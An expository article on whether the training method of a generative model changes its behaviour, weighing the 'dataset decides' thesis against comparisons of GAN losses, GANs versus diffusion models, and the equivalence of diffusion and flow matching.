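# Does the choice of training method change what a generative model becomes?

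## What counts as a training method, and what counts as a different outcome

A generative model is a neural network that produces new text, images or other data resembling its training examples. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities that the network computes from the text so far. An image generator usually starts from random numbers and turns them into a picture. Both define a probability distribution over possible outputs, where some are likely and most are very unlikely, and each text or picture is one draw from that distribution. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers it calculates with, until the draws resemble the training data.

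Researchers have proposed many procedures for making that adjustment, and the papers that introduce them usually report an improvement over older ones. These reports are hard to compare, which Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, blame on weak baselines, obscure tuning and algorithms designed together with the model used to test them. When researchers compare the procedures under equal conditions, the results are often similar. Whether that means the procedure makes no difference depends on what we count as part of the procedure and what we measure at the end.

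### The ingredients of a training run

Every run needs a dataset and an architecture. The architecture is the layout of the network: a convolutional network passes small filters over an image, for instance, while a transformer lets each part of the input draw on every other part. The loss, or objective, is the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For a language model it is typically the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The update rule fixes how the weights change. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write its simplest form as

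$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that the researcher chooses before training. Compute is the total amount of calculation, and it grows with the size of the network and the number of examples it processes.

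Simon and colleagues take the dataset as given, but examples can also come from the model. In some language-model training, the model writes answers during the run, and training raises or lowers the probability of each answer according to a score, so the examples change as the model changes. Other training uses a fixed collection of answers gathered beforehand. Two runs can start from the same human data and still differ in where their examples come from, so the source of the examples is a separate ingredient.

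A training method is the procedure that turns data into a trained model: the loss, the source of the training examples, the order of the stages and the update rule. It excludes the dataset supplied at the start, the architecture and the compute. Every method has hyperparameters, which complicate comparisons because a poor learning rate can make a good method look bad. Some researchers use a narrower definition. In AlgoPerf, the benchmark whose results Kasimbeg and colleagues report, the organisers fix the dataset, the architecture and the loss, and entrants may change little beyond the update rule and how they assemble batches of examples. A tie between two "training algorithms" in this sense therefore doesn't show how two losses would compare.

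### Four meanings of "the same outcome"

Training a model twice with the same method can give slightly different scores, because each run makes random choices, such as the starting weights, that are fixed by a number called the seed. Two methods therefore have different outcomes only if there is a material difference between them, meaning one that is larger than this run-to-run noise and larger than a margin the researchers chose in advance as worth caring about.

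Most papers compare benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and the score is usually an average. Averages discard a great deal. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, give an extreme case in which the score is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that a model assigns to real images outside its training set. Let $p$ be a good image model and $q$ a source of white noise, and build a mixture that draws from $p$ one time in a hundred and from $q$ otherwise. Ninety-nine of every hundred pictures from the mixture are noise. Yet for any image $x$

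$$\log[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)] \ge \log p(x) - \log 100,$$

so the score falls by at most $\log 100$, about 4.61, whereas the scores of different models on images of 32 by 32 pixels can lie thousands apart. On this benchmark the good model and the noise machine practically tie.

A stricter standard requires two models to have the same distribution of outputs, so that any given output to a prompt is as likely from one as from the other. Models that meet this standard will also score the same, on average, on any benchmark built from those prompts. But equal scores don't guarantee equal distributions, in language models too. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 6 billion weights on school mathematics for a hundred passes through the data. The share of test problems it solved with one guess rose more or less steadily.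 The share it solved at least once in a hundred guesses peaked within the first few passes and then dropped, as longer training narrowed the range of its guesses.

Equal test scores don't show that two models will behave the same on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a developer trains two small models, by two methods, on half of the 8,100 possible sums of two two-digit numbers, and tests both on a hundred of the rest. Model A has learned to add column by column and carry. Model B has stored the sums it saw and works out others from nearby ones. For 47 + 38, it retrieves 47 + 37 = 84 and adds one. Each model gets 98 of the hundred right. Given 4,712 + 3,805, Model A adds the columns and gets 8,517, while Model B has no nearby sum to start from and gives a wrong answer. On a hundred sums of four-digit numbers, Model A might get 95 right and Model B none.

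Finally, two methods can reach the same quality but need different amounts of time or computation. AlgoPerf measures time-to-target, the time an algorithm needs on fixed hardware to bring a model to a set score, on nine tasks that range from translation to speech recognition. The result depends on the target and on whether one counts steps or time. Kasimbeg and colleagues found that one implementation of Muon, an update rule whose steps take a lot of computation, did slightly better when they counted steps instead of time. Another implementation rose from sixth place to first when they made the targets 12% easier.

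### Four common measures

Researchers who compare image generators mostly report the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. It measures how far a set of generated images lies from a set of real ones. Inception-v3, a network that classifies photographs, converts each image into 2,048 numbers, its features. One then computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features for the real images ($r$) and for the generated ones ($g$), of which Heusel and colleagues used 50,000. Treating both sets as Gaussian, that is, bell-shaped, gives

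$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_g - \mu_r\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_g + \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_r - 2\,\mathrm{Tr}\big[(\Sigma_g\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\big],$$

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single feature this shrinks to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, with $\sigma$ the standard deviation. FID thus grows when the generated images differ from the real ones on average, and also when they vary too little or too much. Lower is better. For a sense of scale, Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, obtained 14.6 for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 against COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. They describe FID as still the de facto standard, although a lower value need not mean better individual pictures.

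FID ignores the prompt, so researchers use the CLIP score to measure how well an image matches it. CLIP is a pair of networks trained on 400 million images and their captions to convert images and texts into vectors, so that the vectors of a matching pair point in similar directions. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) introduced the score to grade captions. It was the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, with negative values set to zero, multiplied by 2.5. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues) applied it to image generators, averaging the cosine over 50,000 pairs of images and captions and multiplying by 100. The scores varied little between models. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 scored 32.0 and its predecessor DALL-E 2 scored 31.4, but they scored 70.4% and 49.0% when a vision model judged whether their pictures fitted a set of short prompts.

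Open-ended text has no answer key, so a strong language model often acts as the judge. It receives a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. The win rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the tested model's answer over a fixed baseline model's. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. Judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won twice. Longer answers also raise the win rate, according to *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on preference training. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a common test whose standard set has 805 prompts, according to *SP^2DPO* (2026). To account for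 length, it adds a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers were equally long.

Math problems have known correct answers. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released, contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems, 1,000 of them for testing, and each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. In one example, reproduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a girl sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to give the total, 72. Exact-match accuracy is the share of problems with the right final number, so an answer counts as correct even if the reasoning behind it is flawed. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need $10^{16}$ weights to reach 80% through fine-tuning alone (further training on the problems). Two years later *TinyGSM* (2023) reported more than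 80% with small models. Training on synthetic problems with solutions written as Python code raised one model of 1.3 billion weights from 44.6% to 68.2%, and a second network that selected among candidate answers accounted for the rest of the gain.

### The thesis that the dataset decides

James Betker (2023) wrote *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* after almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI, struck by how similar the runs were. Betker claims that almost any model with enough weights, trained for long enough on a given dataset, "converges to the same point". According to the post, large convolutional diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise step by step, produce the same images as generators built on transformers, and models that write an image piece by piece produce the same images as diffusion models. Betker concludes that architecture, hyperparameters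 and optimizer (the update rule) do not determine behaviour: "It's determined by your dataset, nothing else." That list omits the loss, but the second comparison covers it, since piece-by-piece models and diffusion models train on different losses.

Betker's thesis applies to the distribution of outputs and to behaviour in general, not just to scores. It does not cover training efficiency. Betker treats everything apart from the data as a means of delivering compute efficiently, so a method that reaches the same result in half the time is consistent with the thesis. The post is a practitioner's observation. It reports no experiments or measurements, and gives no test for when two sets of images count as the same.

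Theory supports the claim under two conditions. Theis and colleagues note that most training procedures arrive at the true distribution if the model can represent it and the supply of examples is unlimited. If the model cannot represent it, different losses can give very different results. They fitted a single round Gaussian to data from a mixture of several. Maximising likelihood spread it over all the data and the empty space between, while using either of two other measures of distance placed it on one cluster and left out the rest. Betker's "enough weights" covers the requirement that the model can represent the distribution, but no real dataset is unlimited. The claim also had practical support from an earlier comparison of generative adversarial networks (GANs, in which a generator trains against a second network trained to distinguish its images from real ones) that gave every loss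 the same tuning.

A milder version of the thesis appears in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*, which credits the field's milestones to the first large-scale use of new sources of data, such as the web. That could be true even if methods mattered a good deal. Betker's version is riskier, and it has consequences that an experiment could contradict:

- If researchers keep the data and swap one well-tuned method for another, sufficiently large models end up with the same distribution of outputs. A material difference that survived fair tuning and long training would refute this.
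- Gaps between methods shrink as models grow and train longer. A gap that held steady or widened would count against the thesis.
- Models that share a dataset also behave alike on unfamiliar inputs, since Betker writes of model behaviour without restriction. Large models that differed in the way the two adding models do would be a counterexample.
- If researchers change the data and keep everything else, the model changes.

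The effect of changing the data is the easiest of these to confirm. In their work on DALL-E 3, Betker and colleagues trained identical diffusion models on the same images for 500,000 steps and varied only the captions. The models trained on synthetic captions had slightly higher CLIP scores than the model trained on the original captions when tested with original captions, and markedly higher scores when tested with long descriptive captions. This shows that the data matter, but because the experiment used only one method and one architecture, it cannot show whether anything else does.

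The words "long enough" make the thesis hard to refute, because a defender of Betker can always ask for more training steps. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), small networks that classified handwritten digits with matching accuracy still differed internally after 50,000 updates, depending on their earlier training. The paper acknowledges that this does not show the differences are permanent. The word "dataset" can also be read too broadly. When a model writes its own training examples, one could call those examples data and attribute any effect of the method that produced them to the data. That would make the thesis almost impossible to refute. Counting the source of the examples as part of the method avoids this problem.

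## Adversarial training: GAN losses with equal tuning, and GANs against diffusion models

*Are GANs Created Equal?*, by Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), compares GANs and supports Betker's thesis. GANs make a good test case because researchers had proposed many losses for them, each with a mathematical argument for why it should work better. Replacing the adversarial loss with a diffusion model's is a bigger change of method, and researchers have since tested that too, sometimes on nearly identical networks.

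### The two-player game and its losses

In a GAN, the generator $G$ turns a vector of random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. A second network, the discriminator $D$, outputs the probability that an image is real. Training alternates between updating $D$ to better separate real images from generated ones and updating $G$ so that $D$ assigns generated images a higher probability of being real. Ideally, training ends with the generated images having the same distribution as the real ones and $D$ outputting one half for every image.

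The original GAN loss, called minimax, is

$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D(G(z)))], \qquad L_G = \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D(G(z)))],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages over real images and $\mathbb{E}_z$ over random vectors. If real images have density $p_d$ and generated ones $p_g$, the best possible discriminator outputs $p_d(x)/(p_d(x)+p_g(x))$. Against that discriminator, an update that lowers $L_G$ also lowers the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, a measure that is zero when they coincide and $\log 2$ when they don't overlap at all.

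The trouble comes early in training, when the discriminator easily spots generated images. Write $D$ as the sigmoid of a raw output $a$. The slope of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to $a$ is $-D$, so an image that $D$ rates at 0.01 gives the generator almost nothing to learn from. The non-saturating loss keeps $L_D$ and changes the generator's part to

$$L_G = -\mathbb{E}_z[\log D(G(z))].$$

Its slope is $-(1-D)$, which for the same image is 99 times as large.

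The least-squares loss lets $D$ output any number and trains it towards 1 for real images and 0 for generated ones:

$$L_D = \mathbb{E}_x[(D(x)-1)^2] + \mathbb{E}_z[D(G(z))^2], \qquad L_G = \mathbb{E}_z[(D(G(z))-1)^2].$$

The generator's signal now grows with the distance between $D(G(z))$ and 1, so it should fade more slowly than under the original loss.

The Wasserstein loss (WGAN) addresses a different weakness. Suppose every real image sits at the point 0 on a line and every generated image at $\theta$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ for any $\theta$ other than 0, so it gives no hint about which way to move. The Wasserstein distance, the average distance that one would have to carry the generated images to turn them into the real ones, is $|\theta|$ and shrinks steadily as they approach. The loss is simple:

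$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}_x[D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[D(G(z))], \qquad L_G = -\mathbb{E}_z[D(G(z))].$$

The WGAN loss measures the Wasserstein distance only if the output of $D$ never changes faster than its input. WGAN enforces this crudely by clipping the discriminator's weights to a small range. A later version, WGAN GP, replaces clipping with a gradient penalty $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[(\|\nabla D(\tilde x)\|-1)^2]$, where $\tilde x$ lies on a line between a real image and a generated one and $\lambda$ is an additional hyperparameter.

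### Seven losses with the same tuning budget

Lucic and colleagues compared these five losses with two more. DRAGAN adds a gradient penalty near the real images to the original discriminator loss. BEGAN's discriminator is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and its loss is based on the error in the rebuilt image. They also included a variational autoencoder (VAE), which trains without a discriminator.

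All the GANs used the architecture of InfoGAN, an earlier model that none of the seven losses had been designed for. Only BEGAN's discriminator had to differ, and it had matching convolutional layers and approximately the same number of weights. The data were MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and CelebA (celebrity faces). For each model and data set, they drew 100 random hyperparameter settings from wide ranges. The learning rate ranged from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-2}$, the discriminator got either one or five updates per generator update, and settings specific to a loss, such as $\lambda$, also varied. Every five passes through the data, they computed FID between 10,000 generated and 10,000 test images, and they kept the best value from each run. Then they retrained the best setting 50 times with new seeds. Repeating the experiments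 would take about 6.85 years on a single P100 graphics processor.

The mean FID over those 50 runs, with its standard deviation and without outliers, was:

| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 9.8 ± 0.9 | 29.6 ± 1.6 | 72.7 ± 3.6 | 65.6 ± 4.2 |
| Non-saturating | 6.8 ± 0.5 | 26.5 ± 1.6 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 55.0 ± 3.3 |
| Least-squares | 7.8 ± 0.6 | 30.7 ± 2.2 | 87.1 ± 47.5 | 53.9 ± 2.8 |
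| WGAN | 6.7 ± 0.4 | 21.5 ± 1.6 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 41.3 ± 2.0 |
| WGAN GP | 20.3 ± 5.0 | 24.5 ± 2.1 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |
| DRAGAN | 7.6 ± 0.4 | 27.7 ± 1.2 | 69.8 ± 2.0 | 42.3 ± 3.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 22.9 ± 0.9 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 38.9 ± 0.9 |
| VAE | 23.8 ± 0.6 | 58.7 ± 1.2 | 155.7 ± 11.6 | 85.7 ± 3.8 |

Lucic and colleagues concluded that most of the models can reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and that they had no evidence of any loss consistently beating the non-saturating one. But their table shows some large differences. On CelebA, WGAN GP scored 30.0 and the non-saturating loss 55.0, and this gap is many times larger than the variation between seeds. WGAN had a better (lower) mean score than the non-saturating loss on all four data sets, though only by 0.1 on MNIST. The non-saturating loss beat minimax on all four, as expected from the argument about slopes.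 The table does show that no loss was best on every data set, since WGAN GP was the best on CelebA but the worst GAN on MNIST.

The effect of tuning is the stronger evidence for the conclusion. WGAN scored 154.5 on CIFAR-10 with its recommended settings and 55.2 after the search. That improvement of about 99 points is three times the largest gap between any two tuned GAN losses on the same data. A paper that carefully tunes its new loss but runs the old one with default settings could therefore report a large improvement even if the two losses were equally good.

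Lucic and colleagues resampled their 100 runs to compute the best FID that one could expect after trying $k$ settings. The curves for different losses overlapped, so a poor model given many tries could beat a good one given few. This happens because researchers report their best run, and more tries give more chances of a low FID. If one method's FID falls evenly between 40 and 100 and another's between 50 and 110, the best of two tries with the better method averages 60, while the best of twenty with the worse one averages about 53. They found that no statistically significant comparison was possible when only a few settings were tried. They also tested how well tuning carries over between data sets by choosing narrow hyperparameter ranges on Fashion-MNIST and drawing 50 settings from them for the other data sets. The non-saturating loss still performed well and WGAN less so, which is a practical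 argument for the older non-saturating loss even where its best score is worse.

A model that merely stored the training images would get an excellent FID. Lucic and colleagues therefore built a data set of grey-scale pictures of triangles, for which they could approximate precision and recall. Precision is the share of generated pictures that lie within a set distance of some true triangle, which they found by adjusting its corners step by step. For recall, they took 1,024 test triangles, searched for the $z$ that brought the generator's output closest to each, and counted the share that came within the same distance. A generator that draws perfect triangles of only one shape has high precision and low recall. The models differed clearly on this seemingly easy task. The non-saturating loss and WGAN reached high precision and recall, but many others did not, and BEGAN did badly even though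 it had the second-best FID on CelebA.

These results can neither confirm nor refute Betker's thesis, which is about large models. The study used one architecture, small images and mainly one measure, and Lucic and colleagues warn that larger networks and harder data could reveal larger differences. The models were also far from any limit set by the data. Two sets of real CIFAR-10 images have an FID of about 5.2, and no GAN got below 55.

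### Penalties, normalization and architecture

Several of the same researchers soon ran a larger study, *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic and colleagues, 2018). They trained deeper networks on 128-by-128-pixel images of faces and bedrooms, with about 3 million images in the bedroom set. They varied the loss, the architecture, regularization (extra loss terms such as the gradient penalty) and normalization (rescaling quantities inside the network) one at a time. Spectral normalization divides each of the discriminator's weight matrices by the most that matrix can stretch a vector, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change. The gradient penalty belongs to the training method because it is part of the loss, while spectral normalization is closer to architecture because it alters the discriminator itself.

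Kurach and colleagues found that spectral normalization improved the images under the non-saturating, least-squares and Wasserstein losses. The gradient penalty could also help, but finding the right strength took more searching. In one example, the non-saturating loss with a gradient penalty needed at least six hyperparameter settings to get below an FID of 100, while spectral normalization got a better result with two. Batch normalization in the discriminator, which rescales activations across a batch of images, made the results worse. The two architectures they tried gave comparable results. They recommended the non-saturating loss with spectral normalization as the default for a new data set, so the oldest practical loss still worked well once the discriminator was normalized. They also found that different ways of computing FID could change it by more than 10%, enough to cancel out many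 published improvements.

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, reopened the question of the loss. Their simplified GAN, R3GAN, uses a relativistic loss, which rates each generated image against a real one:

$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(D(x) - D(G(z))\big)\big], \qquad L_G = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(D(G(z)) - D(x)\big)\big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Under an ordinary loss the generator can satisfy the discriminator by moving all its images just across a single boundary, even if they end up looking alike. Comparing pairs puts a boundary near every real image, so the generator has to cover them all. R3GAN adds two penalties on the squared slope of $D$: R1, measured at real images, and R2, measured at generated ones.

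To test these parts separately, Huang and colleagues trained a small network on StackedMNIST, a data set with 1,000 equally common kinds of image. With R1 alone, training diverged early under both the classic and the relativistic loss. With both penalties, training was stable under either loss, but the choice of loss affected how much of the data the model covered. The model trained with the classic loss produced 693 of the 1,000 kinds, while the one trained with the relativistic loss produced all of them.

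The balance was different on photographs of faces. Huang and colleagues started from StyleGAN2, a well-known GAN with an FID of 7.52, and removed its many special features, which raised the FID to 12.46. Switching to the new loss lowered it to 11.65, and modernizing the convolutional networks, with about the same number of weights as StyleGAN2, lowered it to 7.05. The loss accounts for about 15% of the total gain, but that share depends on the order of the changes, because they replaced the loss before modernizing the network and never measured the classic loss on the new network. They suspect that the old network limited the score, and they argue that the stable loss made it possible to modernize the network.

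R3GAN also did well against diffusion models. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, at 64 by 64 pixels, it reached an FID of 2.09 with one pass through the network, while EDM, a strong diffusion model, reached 2.23 with 79 passes. R3GAN's recall was 0.59, slightly below the roughly 0.63 of many diffusion models, which suggests that it missed some of the variety in the data. Huang and colleagues took the diffusion scores from other work, so the models did not share a network or a training budget. They also had not tested R3GAN on larger ImageNet pictures or on text-to-image generation.

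### GANs against diffusion in super-resolution

The most carefully matched comparison of GANs and diffusion models comes from image super-resolution, the task of adding detail to a small picture to make a large one. In *Does Diffusion Beat GAN in Image Super Resolution?*, Kuznedelev, Startsev and colleagues (2024) attribute diffusion models' reputation for being better at this task to uneven comparisons between large diffusion models and Real-ESRGAN, a GAN with 17 million weights.

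Kuznedelev and colleagues trained both kinds of model to enlarge pictures from 256 to 1,024 pixels a side. Both used the same 17 million images, the same batch size and nearly the same network, a convolutional design called U-Net. The GAN generator trained first to reproduce the correct pixels and then with the non-saturating loss added. The diffusion model trained to predict the noise in a noisy version of the large picture, with the small picture as a guide, and took 13 steps to produce an image. Each model trained until human raters saw no improvement at three checkpoints in a row, rather than for a fixed number of updates.

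| | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (millions) | 614 | 631 |
| PSNR, pixel accuracy (higher is better) | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| SSIM, local structure (higher is better) | 0.770 | 0.748 |
| LPIPS, perceptual distance (lower is better) | 0.208 | 0.253 |
| Raters' preference, clean inputs | 91% | 9% |
| Raters' preference, degraded inputs | 66% | 34% |
| Seconds per image | 0.24 | 3.20 |

The GAN also converged sooner. Its output almost stopped changing after 40,000 updates with a pixel loss and about 40,000 with the adversarial loss, while the diffusion model needed up to 620,000. Each GAN update takes more computation because it also trains the discriminator, so comparing update counts overstates the saving.

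The same diffusion model beat the small Real-ESRGAN in 85% of comparisons. Someone who ran only the usual test would have concluded that diffusion is far superior, but the test against a GAN of equal size gave the opposite result.

Diffusion models did keep an advantage on inputs badly degraded by blur, noise and compression as well as low resolution. On these, raters preferred SUPIR and DiffBIR, two systems built on large pretrained diffusion models, to the new GAN about 70% of the time. SUPIR has 17.8 billion weights and DiffBIR has 1.7 billion, and both have parts pretrained on other data, so their lead can't be attributed to the training method alone. Kuznedelev and colleagues suggest that knowledge of what objects look like helps more when the input contains less information. They also expect that GANs could do worse on tasks that require many different outputs for one input. Super-resolution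 rarely requires this because the small image determines most of the large one, so it suits GANs.

A smaller experiment had a similar result but is harder to interpret. *SupResDiffGAN a new approach for the Super-Resolution task* (2025) compares seven methods, all trained on ImageNet for 330,000 updates of 8 images each. The GANs had the best LPIPS on every data set. However, they kept their original architectures, while the diffusion methods all used the same U-Net architecture with 50 million weights. Giving every method the same number of updates may also have favoured the GANs. Each method processed about 2.6 million images, whereas the diffusion model of Kuznedelev and colleagues processed about 317 million image crops before its raters stopped seeing progress.

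### Generating images from noise in one step

A generator that starts from pure noise has to produce far more of the image. In *Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained one with an adversarial loss, using a transformer common in diffusion research and the same compressed images as the diffusion models in the comparison. Training diverged even though they used the relativistic loss with both the R1 and R2 penalties. After 20 passes through ImageNet, the FID was still above 170 at each of the three penalty strengths they tried.

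They trace the failure to a gap in the loss. It asks only that the generated images as a group match the real ones, and it leaves open which noise vector should produce which image. Infinitely many generators satisfy it (which is also why two separately trained GANs draw different pictures from the same noise), and the generator keeps drifting among them. Lin and colleagues added a term that favours the shortest route from noise to image,

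$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\tfrac{1}{n}\|G(z)-z\|^2\Big],$$

where $n$ is the number of values in the image. With $\lambda = 0.2$ the FID after 20 passes dropped to about 54. Keeping $\lambda$ at that value for 100 passes gave 29.4, because the term also pulls the output towards the noise itself. Shrinking it gradually to 0.01 gave 8.5. Here one additional term, on a fixed architecture, separated a run that failed from one that worked.

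The comparison with SiT, a flow-matching model (a close relative of diffusion) on the same transformer with about 675 million weights, depends on guidance. Guidance pushes the output towards images that fit their class label more clearly, usually reducing variety. Without guidance, the adversarial model reached an FID of 3.98 in one step, and SiT reached 8.30 in 250. With guidance, SiT was slightly better, at 2.06 against 2.38, but needed 500 passes through the network for each image. The adversarial model scored slightly better than SiT's 2.06 when it used four steps (2.02) or one pass through a generator four times as deep (1.94). SiT also improved, to 1.42, with an extra loss that aligns its internal features with those of a pretrained network.

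Lin and colleagues offer a hypothesis for the unguided result that bears directly on Betker's thesis. They argue that with unlimited capacity, both methods would reproduce the training images. Real networks fall short of that, and the loss determines how, as it did when Theis and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to several clusters. Flow matching penalizes squared error, which rewards covering every kind of image but treats all pixel errors alike, so some outputs look like nothing in the data. A discriminator learns its own measure of similarity and penalizes the generator little for missing a few rare images. If the hypothesis is right, the choice of loss changes the distribution of outputs at any model size that people can train.

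SiT trained for 1,400 passes and the adversarial model for about 120, but this count leaves out the compute used by the discriminator, which is as large as the generator. Lin and colleagues put the total compute at 1.88 times that of AlphaFlow, a one-step method without a discriminator that scored an FID of 2.81. They also had to watch training closely and, for example, go back to an earlier discriminator when progress stalled. For guidance, they trained the generator to make images that a classifier trained on ImageNet labels would assign to the intended class. Inception, the network used to compute FID, was trained on the same labels, so part of the improvement in FID from 3.98 to 2.38 could come from this overlap rather than from better images.

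FID is a weak guide to the image quality of one-step models. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) compares eight models, none of them GANs, at equal numbers of steps and equal guidance. Improved MeanFlow, a one-step model, had an FID of 3.85 on ImageNet, but its images had visibly distorted faces and fine details. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had an FID of 20.1 after 25 steps, but its images were coherent and scored higher on PickScore, an estimate of human preference (22.0 against 20.1). Stable Diffusion was not trained specifically on ImageNet, which worsens its FID but not its images. The one-step results of Lin and colleagues would be more convincing with human ratings like those in the super-resolution study.

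In text-to-image generation, developers have mostly combined the two families. They first train a diffusion model, then distil it by training a faster generator to do in one or a few steps what the diffusion model does in many. Distillation often uses adversarial losses alongside losses based on the diffusion model's predictions. DMD2, for example, needs two stages to produce a one-step generator, and NitroFusion starts its adversarial training from the result of DMD2. *ROAD* (2026) distils large text-to-image models with an adversarial loss alone. It still depends on a diffusion model trained beforehand, so its results are not evidence that a GAN could have learned the task from the start.

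The preparation may matter more than the diffusion loss itself. *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (2026) introduces Priming Models, which train in two stages. The network first learns to remove noise from images at one fixed noise level, a much simpler task than full diffusion training. It then learns to match the distribution of real images, as measured by the features of another network. Training for the second goal from scratch is hard, but the short first stage removed that difficulty. The one-step generator reached an FID of 1.19 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, using about a tenth of the training compute of earlier methods with similar scores. Kuznedelev and colleagues had also trained their super-resolution GAN in two stages, first to reproduce pixels and then adversarially, because adversarial training from scratch left artifacts in the images.

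## Diffusion and flow matching: two names for one family of models

Moving from diffusion to flow matching changes training much less than moving from a GAN to diffusion, which changes the whole procedure. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, while flow matching trains a network to predict the velocity that carries noise to data. Rectified flow, the subject of *Flow Straight and Fast* (2022), is the straight-line version of flow matching. Developers often ask whether diffusion or flow matching is better. In *Diffusion Models and Gaussian Flow Matching*, Gao, Hoogeboom and colleagues (2025) show, mostly with school algebra, that the two are the same generative model as long as generation starts from Gaussian noise.

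### Three predictions from one noisy image

Both approaches make their training examples by mixing a real image $x$ with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ of the same size:

$$z = \alpha x + \sigma\varepsilon.$$

The amounts $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ depend on a time $t$ that runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (pure noise), and together they form the noise schedule. Rectified flow uses $\alpha = 1-t$ and $\sigma = t$. Many diffusion models use a variance-preserving schedule, in which $\alpha^2+\sigma^2=1$. A common example is the cosine schedule, with $\alpha=\cos(\pi t/2)$ and $\sigma=\sin(\pi t/2)$.

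The network receives $z$ and $t$. It can output an estimate $\hat x$ of the clean image, an estimate $\hat\varepsilon$ of the noise, or an estimate $\hat u$ of the velocity $u=\varepsilon-x$. Because $z$, $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ are known, any one of these gives the other two. From the clean image,

$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{z-\alpha\hat x}{\sigma}, \qquad \hat u = \hat\varepsilon-\hat x.$$

Starting from the noise, $\hat x = (z-\sigma\hat\varepsilon)/\alpha$. Starting from the velocity, one replaces $\varepsilon$ by $u+x$ in the mixing formula and solves for $x$:

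$$\hat x = \frac{z-\sigma\hat u}{\alpha+\sigma}, \qquad \hat\varepsilon = \frac{z+\alpha\hat u}{\alpha+\sigma}.$$

Some diffusion models predict a slightly different velocity, $v=\alpha\varepsilon-\sigma x$, which converts in the same way.

No network can recover $x$ exactly, since many images could have produced the same $z$. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of those images, weighted by how probable each one is. *Score Distillation of Flow Matching Models* (Zhou, Gu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the ideal predictions of noise and velocity follow from this average by the same formulas. The score function, which is the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable, also follows from the average, because it equals the ideal noise prediction divided by $-\sigma$. A perfect noise predictor and a perfect velocity predictor therefore contain the same information.

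### One sampling step, computed both ways

To generate an image, a model starts from pure noise and moves to lower noise levels step by step. DDIM, the standard deterministic sampler for diffusion models, estimates the clean image and the noise, then mixes them again in the proportions for the next time $s$:

$$z_s = \alpha_s\hat x+\sigma_s\hat\varepsilon.$$

A flow-matching model moves along its predicted velocity for a short time, which mathematicians call an Euler step:

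$$z_s = z_t+(s-t)\,\hat u.$$

With $\alpha=1-t$ and $\sigma=t$ these are the same step, because

$$(1-s)\hat x+s\hat\varepsilon = \big[(1-t)\hat x+t\hat\varepsilon\big]+(s-t)(\hat\varepsilon-\hat x) = z_t+(s-t)\hat u.$$

If a pixel has value 0.4 at $t=0.5$ and the network estimates its clean value as 0.6, the noise estimate is $(0.4-0.5\times0.6)/0.5=0.2$. To reach $s=0.25$, DDIM computes $0.75\times0.6+0.25\times0.2=0.5$. The velocity is $0.2-0.6=-0.4$, so the Euler step also gives $0.4+(-0.25)\times(-0.4)=0.5$.

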